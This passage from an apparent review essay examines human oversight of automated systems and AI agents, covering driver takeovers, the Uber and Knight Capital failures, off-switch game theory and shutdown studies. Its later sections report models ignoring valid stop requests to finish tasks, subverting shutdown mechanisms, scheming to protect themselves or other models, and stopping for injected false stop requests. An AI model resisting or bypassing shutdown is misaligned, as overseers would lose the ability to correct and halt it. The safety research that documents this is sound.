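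The times can be shorter on real roads. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. The drivers were presumably test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so the figure may be a poor guide to how quickly someone watching a film would take over.

The average takeover time is the wrong basis for a time budget. Most drivers take over fairly quickly but a few take much longer, so a budget equal to the average is too short for them. Zhang and colleagues also found that takeover times varied more in conditions where the average was longer. In one experiment reviewed by Liang and colleagues, young drivers without a phone took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic, where there is also less room for a mistake. Liang and colleagues propose adapting the budget to the driver and the situation by predicting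 the takeover time and adding a buffer.

The danger continues after the driver takes control. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. They examined 6,206 in which the driver was only keeping to a lane or following another car. In 65.6% of the cases where drivers braked or steered, they started before the automation switched off, so many of them were responding to the road rather than to the handover.

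In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still closing in on the one ahead when the automation switched off. Wang and Zhou compared the shortest time to collision in the five seconds before that moment with the shortest in the five seconds after it. It was shorter afterwards in 78.5% of cases, and when drivers braked, it reached its minimum on average about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off. A closing gap keeps closing until the brakes have slowed the car enough, so this isn't evidence of bad driving. But a time margin that ends when the driver touches the pedal allows about a second too much. The data can't show how often drivers miss a hazard, since every clip contains a takeover.

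### Tempe: a driver who wasn't watching

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour, with an operator in the driver's seat. She could have taken over at any moment by braking, steering or accelerating. The American transport safety board reconstructed the last seconds in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

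| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The system detects the pedestrian and classes her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver would have the pedestrian in view |
| 1.2 | The system recognises an emergency and holds back its braking for one second, without an alert |
| 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds |
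| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

The system repeatedly reclassified the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle or something unknown, discarding her earlier positions each time, so it could not predict where she was going. Uber had introduced the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, and it relied on the operator to act in an emergency.

The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond, and concludes that this would likely have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The takeover studies support this qualified conclusion, since four seconds is more than most drivers need, but many would have been too late with only two.

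This operator could take over promptly when warned. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned her that it was disengaging, and she took manual control three seconds later. The only warning before the crash came 0.2 seconds before impact. To act in time, she needed to have been watching already, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road.

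In Sterz and colleagues' terms, she had causal power but no epistemic access. It is less clear whether she lacked self-control. Watching a show is a choice, unlike mind-wandering, but the NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Complacency is worse with more reliable systems, so an operator may be least attentive when the system has an excellent record.

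Uber had also removed other protections. About five months earlier, it had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. It had cameras pointing at the operators but rarely checked the footage. It had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. In Volvo's simulations, that braking system avoided the collision in 17 out of 20 variations of the pedestrian's path, and in the other three it cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour.

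The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor supervision as a contributing cause. Before the crash, Uber had assumed that its operators were paying attention. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second operator back in the car and installed a camera system that alerts operators who look away for several seconds and reports them to a supervisor.

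### Knight Capital: a correction that made things worse

Staff at Knight Capital, an American share-trading firm, were watching when their system went wrong, and they tried to fix it. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the American financial regulator, describes what happened. Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the order's findings.

Knight used an automatic router that split customers' share orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In late July 2012 it installed new code on the router's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. In 2005 Knight had also moved the counter that showed when an order was complete, so Power Peg would no longer stop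 at that point.

On 1 August, 212 customer orders triggered more than four million trades by the router in about 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

From about 8:01, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". These were the first sign of trouble, and the market didn't open until 9:30, so Knight had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before any of those trades took place. But Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them, so in practice the emails gave them no extra time to act.

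After the market opened, senior staff saw enormous positions building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring tool didn't show limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the enormous positions were coming from.

The staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. This was an understandable guess, since the trouble had started the day the new code went into use. But those seven servers had been working correctly, and without the new code they began to run Power Peg too. The staff had causal power and the right intentions, but they made things worse because they had misdiagnosed the fault.

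Disconnecting the router would have stopped the trades even if nobody had found the bug. It would also have interrupted genuine orders and left Knight holding the shares it had already bought. An engineer who expects to find the bug within five minutes may well want to keep looking, but at Knight's rate of loss five minutes cost about $50 million. The SEC concluded that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. It also faulted Knight for not linking its financial limits to an automatic block on new orders. Such a block could have stopped the trading before anyone knew what Power Peg was.

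### Do people catch an AI system's errors?

Knight's staff could at least see that something was badly wrong. An AI agent's mistakes are often harder to see because they arrive as finished work that looks fine. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 people who completed programming tasks with a coding agent. Depending on the task, the agent produced correct code, code with a silent defect that passed the automatic checks, or code that visibly failed them. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident.

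Many of the participants who missed defects ran generic checks that could not have revealed the particular defect, and some produced evidence of the defect but misread it. The amount of checking people do is therefore a poor measure of oversight. In earlier interviews with 12 regular users of AI, one recalled that an invented citation had "snapped me out of it" and led to more careful checking, but a silent defect gives people no such warning.

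Better displays don't necessarily make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies with an agent that operates a computer. People who read a long record of the agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. A new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Saving time is useful when there is little time to act, but extra confidence without extra accuracy could make a reviewer stop checking too early.

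In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the ratings. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught larger errors more often, finding 29% of those that were off by two points and 55% of those that were off by four.

When errors are rare, even a 10% false-alarm rate can make most objections mistaken. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions and 50 of them are wrong. Reviewers who perform like these experts would catch 22 of the wrong decisions and miss 28. They would also object to 95 of the 950 correct ones, so about four out of five objections would be mistaken. If every objection led to an override, the reviewers would reverse more correct decisions than wrong ones. That might still be worthwhile if a wrong approval kills someone and a wrong refusal only causes a delay.

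People do better when they can draw on something the machine doesn't have. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) followed a human who worked with a team of AI agents in three experiments. The human caught errors made by other team members in 18%, 8% and 18% of all corrections, and the lead agent did so in 18%, 25% and 22%. These percentages cover only the errors that the team corrected, so they don't show how many it missed. The agents often found problems in code and logs, while the human noticed results that made no physical sense. The human made only one repair in all three experiments, so this person helped mostly by noticing errors.

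Many organisations depend on such reviewers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a human intervened and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. Systems that perform equally well on a benchmark can still require different amounts of human review. The paper also cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

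### Green's criticism of oversight policies

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies that call for human oversight. His first objection is that these policies assume abilities that people mostly lack. In the research he reviews, people defer to bad advice from algorithms and also override good advice, and explanations of the algorithm's output don't reliably help. Sterz and colleagues also mention the irony that organisations often bring in an AI system because it is supposed to decide better than human experts, and then ask the same experts to catch its mistakes.

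Even a person who could find the errors may not have time to do so. In *Green*, a university news item, Hindi (2025) quotes Green as saying that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

Green's second objection is that the policies can make faulty algorithms look acceptable. Instead of defending a dubious risk score, an agency can point to the official who signs off on it. If the official catches few errors, the public gets an algorithm that nobody has properly justified, along with a false sense of security.

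There is evidence on the other side, some of which Green acknowledges. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff at a child-welfare hotline used an algorithm that scored the risk to children. When a technical fault made it display wrong scores for some children, the staff were less likely to follow those scores than the correct ones. They had other information about the families, much as the human in the X-ray experiments could check a result against physics. Sterz and colleagues add that training people on a system's errors can help them spot such errors later, though the benefits of training have been inconsistent.

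They also describe a method that improves decisions by giving people fewer options. The machine draws up a short list of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the list has only one answer, the machine decides. Otherwise, a person picks from the list. For certain tasks, this led to more correct answers than letting people choose freely. But people lose some control, because they can't overrule the machine when the right answer is missing from the list.

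People catch visible failures well, and they catch some hidden ones when they have independent information, so Green's criticism is too strong if it means that people can't oversee algorithms at all. But it is a good objection to any rule that assumes they can, since the same reviewer may do well with one system and badly with another. Green proposes that before an agency puts an algorithm into use, it should have to justify using it at all and show evidence that people can oversee it in the way the policy requires.

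An agency could get that evidence by planting known errors among ordinary cases, as the EduPanel researchers did, and counting how many the reviewers correct. The reviewers would need their usual caseload and deadlines, and they shouldn't know which day the errors are coming. Uber's operator could probably have passed an announced test, since she took over within three seconds when the car warned her.

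## Will an AI agent obey when told to stop?

A surprise test can show whether a person would step in, but not how the machine will respond. An ordinary machine's response is rarely in doubt. The automatic system on the 737 MAX kept pushing the nose down after each correction, which may have felt like resistance, but it didn't plan how to get around the pilots or their switches.

A goal-directed system chooses actions by their expected results, and those results depend on whether someone switches it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a line from Stuart Russell, a co-author: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". For a robot that plans only to deliver coffee, a person reaching for its switch is an obstacle, just as a locked door is. Staying on is useful for almost any task, so a machine can have a reason to resist being switched off even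 if nobody programmed it to preserve itself, contrary to what some people had argued.

### Asking and enforcing

The shop owner whose AI agent is sending out wrong refunds can type "stop", but this stop request works only if the model complies. The owner can also use an enforced stop, a control in the software around the model that works whether or not the model complies.

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) compared telling AI agents to stop with having software stop them. Six models worked on a simulated task, and partway through, a message telling them to halt appeared in the results of one of their tools. When stopping was left to the models, they stopped in 28 of 120 trials (23%). Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in all 20 of its trials, while the other five models stopped in 8 of 100. In another 120 trials, the surrounding software checked for the same message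 and ended the agent's loop when it appeared, which worked every time.

Munirathinam points out that the software cannot fail to end the loop once the message reaches it, so the perfect score is less impressive than it looks. The trials mainly confirmed that the code ran properly with six real models and never stopped an agent by mistake. The 23% does measure how models behaved, but several of them were already old, and the rate depends heavily on the choice of models.

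An earlier experiment in the same study distinguished between noticing a request to stop and obeying it. Two older OpenAI models were checking the health of a server when the halt message arrived. They never mentioned the message in the 20 trials where it came at the end of a command's output. They mentioned it in all 20 trials where it came as a message in the conversation, but only after running the rest of their commands. They did not stop in any of the 40 trials. Asking an agent not to begin seems to work better. When a server displayed a notice at login that it was closed to automated access, four models withdrew in 66 of 80 trials, though the task and some of the models were different.

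An enforced stop is the better safeguard, but it works only on processes running inside the software that enforces it. It can't stop a helper agent already running on another company's server, and it may fail if the agent can edit the program that is supposed to stop it. This is why the report accompanying the Singapore Consensus calls for agents to be unable to tamper with the means of stopping them. An agent's behavior before anyone tries to stop it therefore matters even when the stop is enforced.

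### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask when a machine would do better by leaving its off switch alone. In their model, a robot considering an action can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth zero; or announce the action and wait for the human to let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot aims to produce value for the human but is uncertain how much the action is worth to her.

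Suppose the action is to send a batch of refunds. The agent estimates that the batch is worth +10 to the owner with probability 0.8, and −20 with probability 0.2 because the refunds may be going to the wrong customers. Acting at once is worth

$$0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 20 = 4.$$

If the agent waits and the owner never makes a mistake, she allows the good batches and stops the bad ones, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. Her decision gives the agent information it didn't have. If she instead makes the wrong choice at a rate $e$, whichever kind of batch it is, waiting is worth

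$$0.8 \times 10 \times (1-e) - 0.2 \times 20 \times e = 8 - 12e.$$

Waiting is worth more than 4 only while $e$ is below one third. If the owner errs 10% of the time, waiting is worth 6.8, and the agent does best by leaving her switch alone. If she errs 40% of the time, waiting is worth 3.2, and the agent does better by bypassing her. If she decides by tossing a coin, waiting is worth only 2, because her presses then carry no information about the batch.

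Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general version of the first case. If the human always chooses what is best for her, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. But a robot that is certain the action is good has a reason to bypass the human if there is any chance she will err. If it is sure the batch is worth +10, it gets 10 by acting and 10 × (1 − e) by waiting, where e is the chance of human error.

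This can be a problem even if the agent isn't completely certain. If it puts the chance of a good batch at 95%, acting is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.5e, where e is the owner's error rate, so waiting is better only if that rate is below about 9.5%. The experts who reviewed ratings of teaching videos missed 56% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. If the owner did as well, waiting would be worth about 4.96 to an agent that is 80% confident and acting would be worth 4, so the agent would wait. To an agent that is 95% confident, waiting would be worth 7.99 and acting 8.5, so it would act without waiting for her decision.

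Real people may do better than this, because they make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who errs less when the stakes are higher, and find the same trade-off between the robot's uncertainty and the human's errors. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, with an imperfectly rational human, a robot leaves its switch working only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty may still not be enough, as the example of the owner who errs 40% of the time shows.

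A machine should sometimes ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. But the agent decides when to ignore the switch using its own estimate of how often the person errs. Suppose the shop owner errs 5% of the time, but the agent's estimate is 40%. The agent will bypass the button, so she can't correct the estimate by pressing it.

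Making the agent as uncertain as possible doesn't solve this. An agent with no information about what the human values has no basis for choosing which action to propose. In the paper's simulations, agents produced less value when they were more uncertain than the evidence warranted, and the loss was larger when they had more actions to choose from. The model also assumes that the human's decision is the agent's only source of further information. If there were other sources, the agent might do best to disable the switch, gather the information and decide for itself.

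### Learning from interruptions

In the off-switch game, the robot reasons about one decision. Many systems instead learn by trial and error from rewards, and repeated interruptions can change what they learn. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that can either sort boxes inside or fetch boxes from outside. In a simplified version, sorting a box earns a reward of 0.6 and fetching one earns 1. It rains half the time, and then someone shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors. If it could reach its off button, it might instead learn to disable the button, since every trip would then earn 1.

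Orseau and Armstrong call a learning system safely interruptible if, in the long run, it learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. They model an interruption as a temporary replacement of the system's choice of action. Whether interruptions affect what the system learns depends on its learning rule. Sarsa, a standard method, values a situation by the action the system actually takes next, even if that action was forced. If a robot using Sarsa is interrupted when it is outside, for example, it can learn to value being outside less. Q-learning, another standard method, instead uses the value of the best action available, even if an interruption forced a different one. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa isn't, but that a small change to Sarsa's update rule makes it safely interruptible.

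The proof for Q-learning has demanding assumptions. The designers must have chosen the right rewards, and the robot must be able to get from any state to any other, which rules out irreversible mistakes. The robot must also keep trying every action in every state forever. A button that always worked could prevent it from ever exploring some states, so the button has to fail at random, with a probability that shrinks towards zero. One schedule that meets the proof's conditions sets the probability of failure at step $t$ to $1/\log t$. About 14% of presses would then fail after a thousand steps, and about 7% after a million. Each step gives the button a new chance to work, so someone who keeps pressing soon succeeds, and other permitted schedules start with fewer failures. Random failure is still an odd property for a safety device, and it would break ISO's rule that an emergency stop must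 be available at all times.

The guarantee is that interruptions don't teach the system to avoid or seek them. Orseau and Armstrong show that even an idealised agent, one that learns to act well in any deterministic world a computer could simulate, can have this property. High intelligence therefore doesn't necessarily make a learner resist interruption, but they leave open whether every learning method can be made safe in this way. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, found that some common algorithms ignore such interventions completely, while others try to varying degrees to avoid the ones that reduce their reward. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists policy-gradient methods among those that need modification. Developers now commonly use such methods to train language models, so the result for Q-learning offers little reassurance about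 those models.

It also does not cover interruptions that a system can foresee. If someone switches the warehouse robot off at two o'clock every night, the robot should prepare by putting down its box. Orseau and Armstrong say that handling such predictable interruptions may require a completely different solution. A language model can also produce a plan that takes shutdown into account the first time anyone tries to stop it, because its training text contains many descriptions of machines being switched off.

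### What would guarantee control?

A system might obey every stop request and still keep people from making one. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, imagine a chatbot trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. It could open a new chat window after the user asks it to stop, or it could steer the conversation so that the user never asks. They define three conditions that together rule out both:

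- *Obedience*: if the human requests shutdown, the system shuts down, along with any helper agents it has created.
- *Vigilance*: the human requests shutdown whenever, given what they can observe, stopping is better than continuing.
- *Caution*: at whatever point the human stops the system, the expected result is no worse than a neutral level, which they set at zero.

In symbols, obedience is

$$P(S = 0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H = 0)) = 1,$$

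where $H = 0$ is a request to shut down and $S = 0$ means that the system has shut down. The "do" means that we imagine someone making the request regardless of whether they had a reason to. A system that obeys only the requests it happens to receive meets a weaker condition.

Carey and Everitt call a system shutdown instructable if it obeys requests to stop, ensures that the human is vigilant, and is cautious. They prove that the human's expected outcome is then at least neutral. A vigilant human asks the system to stop whenever stopping is better than continuing, and the system obeys. If the human doesn't ask, continuing must be at least as good as stopping. So the expected outcome is never worse than if the system stopped every time, and caution ensures that stopping every time is at least neutral.

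Caution is required because an agent that obeys requests to shut down can still make shutting down harmful. Suppose the refund agent moves the only copy of the shop's accounts into its own memory. It would still shut down if the owner asked, but she would lose the accounts, so a sensible owner with good information wouldn't ask.

Carey and Everitt also describe systems that stop at the right times without following instructions. Their example is a chatbot that manipulates the user into asking for the opposite of what they want, works out what they want, and then does the opposite of what they asked. The user gets the right result every time but has no control over the chatbot. If the user came to care mainly about being obeyed, the chatbot would still invert the instruction. Carey and Everitt prove that the system's obedience and the person's vigilance together are exactly what protects a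 person who changes their mind, as long as the change doesn't make them less vigilant. The proof gives a good reason to want effective control even over a machine that already does what people want.

None of the earlier methods they examine guarantees all this. One gives the system a compensating reward when someone stops it, so it loses nothing by stopping, but the system then has no reason to make sure its helpers can stop too. Under an improved version, the system prepares for a stop but has no incentive to keep the human informed. The approach behind the off-switch game can fail if the human is unreliable or the system starts from wrong estimates of what people value.

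Carey and Everitt propose maximising the reward for the task subject to the three conditions. This works by definition, but checking vigilance and caution requires knowing what the human values. They admit that a designer who knew this could build a system that pursues it, and would have much less need for a stop button. The conditions also require success with probability one, and Tom falls well short of that because he prevents only 88% of collisions. The conditions are more useful as a list of what a designer has to approximate than as a standard that any real system could meet.

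Obedience also requires a definition of shutdown. Carey and Everitt point out that cutting a system's power may be dangerous if the system runs an electricity network, and may achieve nothing if it has passed its work to other agents.

### Runtime controllability

Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position: AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability*, apply these concerns to agents already in use. By controllability they mean that explicit signals can reliably stop, override, redirect or restrict an AI system while it runs, and that the system works normally when there are no such signals. This is runtime controllability, which has little to do with the rank test. They set five requirements, which in the shop would mean the following:

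- *Authority*: the owner's stop outranks the agent's task and anything the agent reads along the way.
- *Interruptibility*: the refunds stop in time, and the agent doesn't continue them through another tool or a helper.
- *Runtime enforceability*: something blocks forbidden payments while the agent is running, so that the owner isn't relying on its training alone.
- *Persistence*: a stop given at ten o'clock still holds at noon, after a hundred more messages.
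- *Auditability*: a record shows who stopped what, and what happened next.

The requirements apply to the whole system, including the software around the model. An agent whose model ignores every stop request could therefore still meet them if that software reliably stops the agent.

Li and colleagues then tested OpenClaw, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.2, on 900 high-risk tasks. Each task combined a harmful or restricted objective with a condition that should have held the agent back. The agent failed to yield in 63% of cases. It failed in 58% with safety instructions from OpenClaw's public library of add-ons, and in 59% with a system that automatically selects which skills the agent uses.

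These figures are good evidence that such add-ons do little on tasks of this kind, but they don't show how often a user's attempt to stop an agent fails. The researchers produced the tasks with techniques for tricking models into misbehaving and kept those with a real conflict between the objective and the condition, so 63% is not the failure rate to expect in ordinary work. The agent received each task as a prompt that included the condition, and nobody intervened while it worked. The score also combines several kinds of failure, including continuing to plan after a stop signal and merely giving enough detail for someone else to pursue the harmful objective.

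The test also can't support the paper's main claim that controllability is a different property from alignment, the shaping of a model's behaviour to fit human values. An agent that refused all 900 tasks would get a perfect score even if it had no working stop mechanism. Li and colleagues expect the objection that better alignment would remove these failures, and reply that people need a way to step in when alignment is imperfect. That is a good argument, but supporting it would require a test in which someone stops an agent during harmless work. They also grant that tighter control can make an agent less useful, and that somebody has to decide who may interrupt it. They propose a control layer that every tool call must pass through, but the test did not include it.

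### Do current models stop when asked?

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues came closer to such a test in *ShutdownMod* (October 2026). They took records of agents working on programming tasks, inserted a stop request, and gave the result to a model to see what it would do next. They tested seven models with six wordings of the request, inserted at ten positions in each of 150 records, for a total of 63,000 trials. The models could check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from the trusted operator.

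With this check available, most models nearly always complied. The overall rate of non-compliance was 0.8% on one standard set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% on records of real developers at work. The check made a large difference. On the command-line tasks, Biyani and colleagues also ran the models without it, and separately hid false stop requests in files and query results that the models read during their work:

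| Model | Didn't comply, with signature check | Didn't comply, without it | Stopped for a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

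Without the check, the models that are easiest to stop also tend to be the easiest to trick. Gemini ignored only 4% of the genuine requests but stopped for 26 of the 32 false ones. Fable 5 stopped for one false request but ignored almost a quarter of the genuine ones. If an agent halts whenever it reads the word "stop", anyone who can put text in front of it can halt it. This risk also makes the low rates in Munirathinam's study look less damning, since a halt message at the end of a command's output is hard to tell from an attack.

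Uncertainty about the sender doesn't explain all of the non-compliance. On the real developers' records, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had checked the signature and found it valid. Some models explained that they wanted to finish or submit their work first. When Kimi was told that it had used 95% of its budget and must stop immediately, it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Such explanations may not be the real cause of the behaviour, but they fit a system that puts the task ahead of the instruction. In 77% of the non-compliant responses from runs without a signature check, the agent kept working without stating a refusal, so someone watching only for refusals would miss them.

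Compliance also depended on how the request was worded. On the developers' records, Qwen failed to comply with 18.2% of plain requests to stop now, three times its average of 6.1% on those records. Four of the seven models always complied there. These records may be the best guide to real use. Other AI models that judged the transcripts found them about as hard to distinguish from ordinary use as genuine conversations were, whereas the benchmark tasks were obvious tests. A model may behave better when it recognises a test.

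Biyani and colleagues caution that the models' commands were blocked and that an output of "terminate" doesn't prove that a running process would stay stopped. An agent that talked its operator out of ever sending a request to stop would count as fully compliant, a gap that Carey and Everitt's vigilance condition is meant to fill. All the tasks involved software, and the models' goals came from the prompt, so the results don't cover a model with a hidden goal of its own.

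*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports that, across thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials, several models sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. How often they did so varied widely between models and with the wording of the instructions. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers found that scheming or sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared when the prompt didn't stress the importance of the goal. The same article describes a team at two Californian universities that saw models protect other models from shutdown without any such language in the prompt, so wording can't fully explain the behavior.

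The shop owner needs more than a request button, even with a good model. At GPT-5.6-Sol's failure rate of 0.3%, a company that stops its agents a thousand times a day would see about three failures a day, and these might not be random. If the model ignores requests mainly when it is close to finishing a large task, the failures could be the cases where stopping matters most. The request is still useful as a first step, because an agent that complies can record which refund is in progress before it stops. A few seconds later, the surrounding software can cut off the agent's access to the bank, whether or not it has complied. This resembles a category 1 stop, in which the machine brakes under control before the power goes off.

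### Measuring whether an agent changes course

Telling genuine stop requests from false ones is part of the wider problem of controlling who can steer a model. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) distinguishes authorised steerability, which is how reliably builders and users can get the behaviour they intend, from unauthorised steerability, which is how easily attackers can get behaviour that should be off limits. Safety requires high authorised steerability, and security requires low unauthorised steerability. It is hard to have both when a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because attackers can then change the model in all the ways its builders can.

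Hoscilowicz measures steerability by how far a short added instruction shifts a model's answers. In one version of Alibaba's Qwen3, 82% of answers proposed things like avoiding shutdown or copying itself when the instruction encouraged such behaviour, and 3% did when it forbade it. Among the versions with further training to follow instructions or to reason, the larger models proposed such things less often than the smaller ones when told not to. This is weak evidence against the idea that more capable models must be harder to control. In the version described above, the rates under the forbidding instruction were 4.2% for the smaller model and 2.8% for the larger one, a difference of about one of the test's 76 scenarios. Another AI model did the scoring, and the answers were text instead of actions.

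People who oversee agents often want to redirect them rather than stop them. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which users interrupt web-browsing agents partway through long tasks to add to, revise or withdraw their requests. According to Munirathinam's summary of the paper, strong models still have difficulty with these interruptions.

A proposal by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, would turn this into a score. A user intervenes at some decision point with an instruction $u$, and the agent then follows a path $\tau'$, meaning a sequence of actions. An evaluator compares it with the path $\tau^*_u$ that the user intended. Steerability is the average similarity over many interventions:

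$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathrm{sim}(\tau', \tau^*_u)\,\big].$$

This measure tracks effective control more closely than a count of acknowledgements would, because an agent that replies "understood" and carries on gets a low score. But someone has to write down the intended path for each intervention, and Wang and colleagues have proposed the measure but not yet tested agents with it.

The result also depends heavily on how similarity is measured. Suppose the owner tells her agent to ask before paying any refund above €500, and the intended path has 50 steps. The agent gets 48 of them right but pays two refunds of €900 without asking. If similarity is the share of matching steps, the agent scores 0.96, the same as one that asked every time but wrote two log entries in the wrong format. To measure control, the score would have to give more weight to the steps the intervention was supposed to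 change.

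## Is the power to intervene enough for meaningful human control, and is it necessary?

A shop owner who can reliably stop and redirect her refund agent has effective control over it. She may still lack meaningful human control, the kind that justifies holding people responsible for what a machine does. Some philosophers think that people can have meaningful human control even over a machine that nobody can stop. According to Liu and Xu's *Human-controllable AI* (2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, in the debate about autonomous weapons. The best-known philosophical account of it builds on a theory of responsibility from the 1990s.

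### The learner and the instructor

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza imagine a learner driving a car with dual controls. She wants to turn right and does so. The instructor also wants the car to go right, so he leaves his controls alone. If she had started to go any other way, he would have taken over and turned the car right. The car would have gone right whatever she did, but she still steers it, and for her own reasons. Fischer and Ravizza call this guidance control. They call the instructor's power to send the car another way regulative control.

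The learner has no effective control over the car's direction because she cannot change it. Yet if she deliberately turns right, into a crowd, she is surely responsible, and so is the instructor who lets her. Fischer and Ravizza conclude that responsibility for an action requires guidance control but not the power to bring about a different outcome.

Kozlovski (2025) summarises the two conditions for guidance control in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*. First, a person's decision must come from a process that responds to reasons, meaning that she can recognise reasons for and against an action and act on them. The learner meets this condition if, for example, she would have tried to brake for a child in the road. Second, the process must be her own, so a driver who has been drugged or brainwashed may not be responsible for where the car goes.

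### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven adapted these conditions to machines. A machine such as a delivery robot has no moral reasons of its own, so their tracking condition requires it to respond to "the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". Their tracing condition requires that the system's conduct be traceable to at least one of its designers or users who understands what the system can do and their own responsibility for it.

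Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) explain in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that a system tracks a reason if its behaviour would be different if the reason were different. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare this to the mercury in a thermometer, which moves with the temperature but not with the humidity. A robot that brakes for people but not for shadows tracks the reason not to hurt anyone, whereas a robot that brakes at random might spare a pedestrian without tracking any reason.

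The robot that mistook a pedestrian for a shadow failed to track the relevant reason. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the people and institutions around a machine as part of the system. If Tom reliably stops the robot whenever it makes this mistake, the robot and Tom together do track that reason. An override can therefore be one way to meet the tracking condition.

The power to intervene can't meet the condition by itself, as a thought experiment that Kozlovski discusses shows. Herbert has the final say on hiring at his company, and he can ignore any recommendation from the software that advises him whom to reject. He rejects an applicant called April on its advice, not knowing that the software is biased against Black women. The software gives no reasons, and Herbert justifiably trusts it because it is accredited. He could have overruled it, but neither he nor the software responds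 to the reason against discrimination. Sterz and colleagues describe a worse case, a racist overseer who discriminates on purpose.

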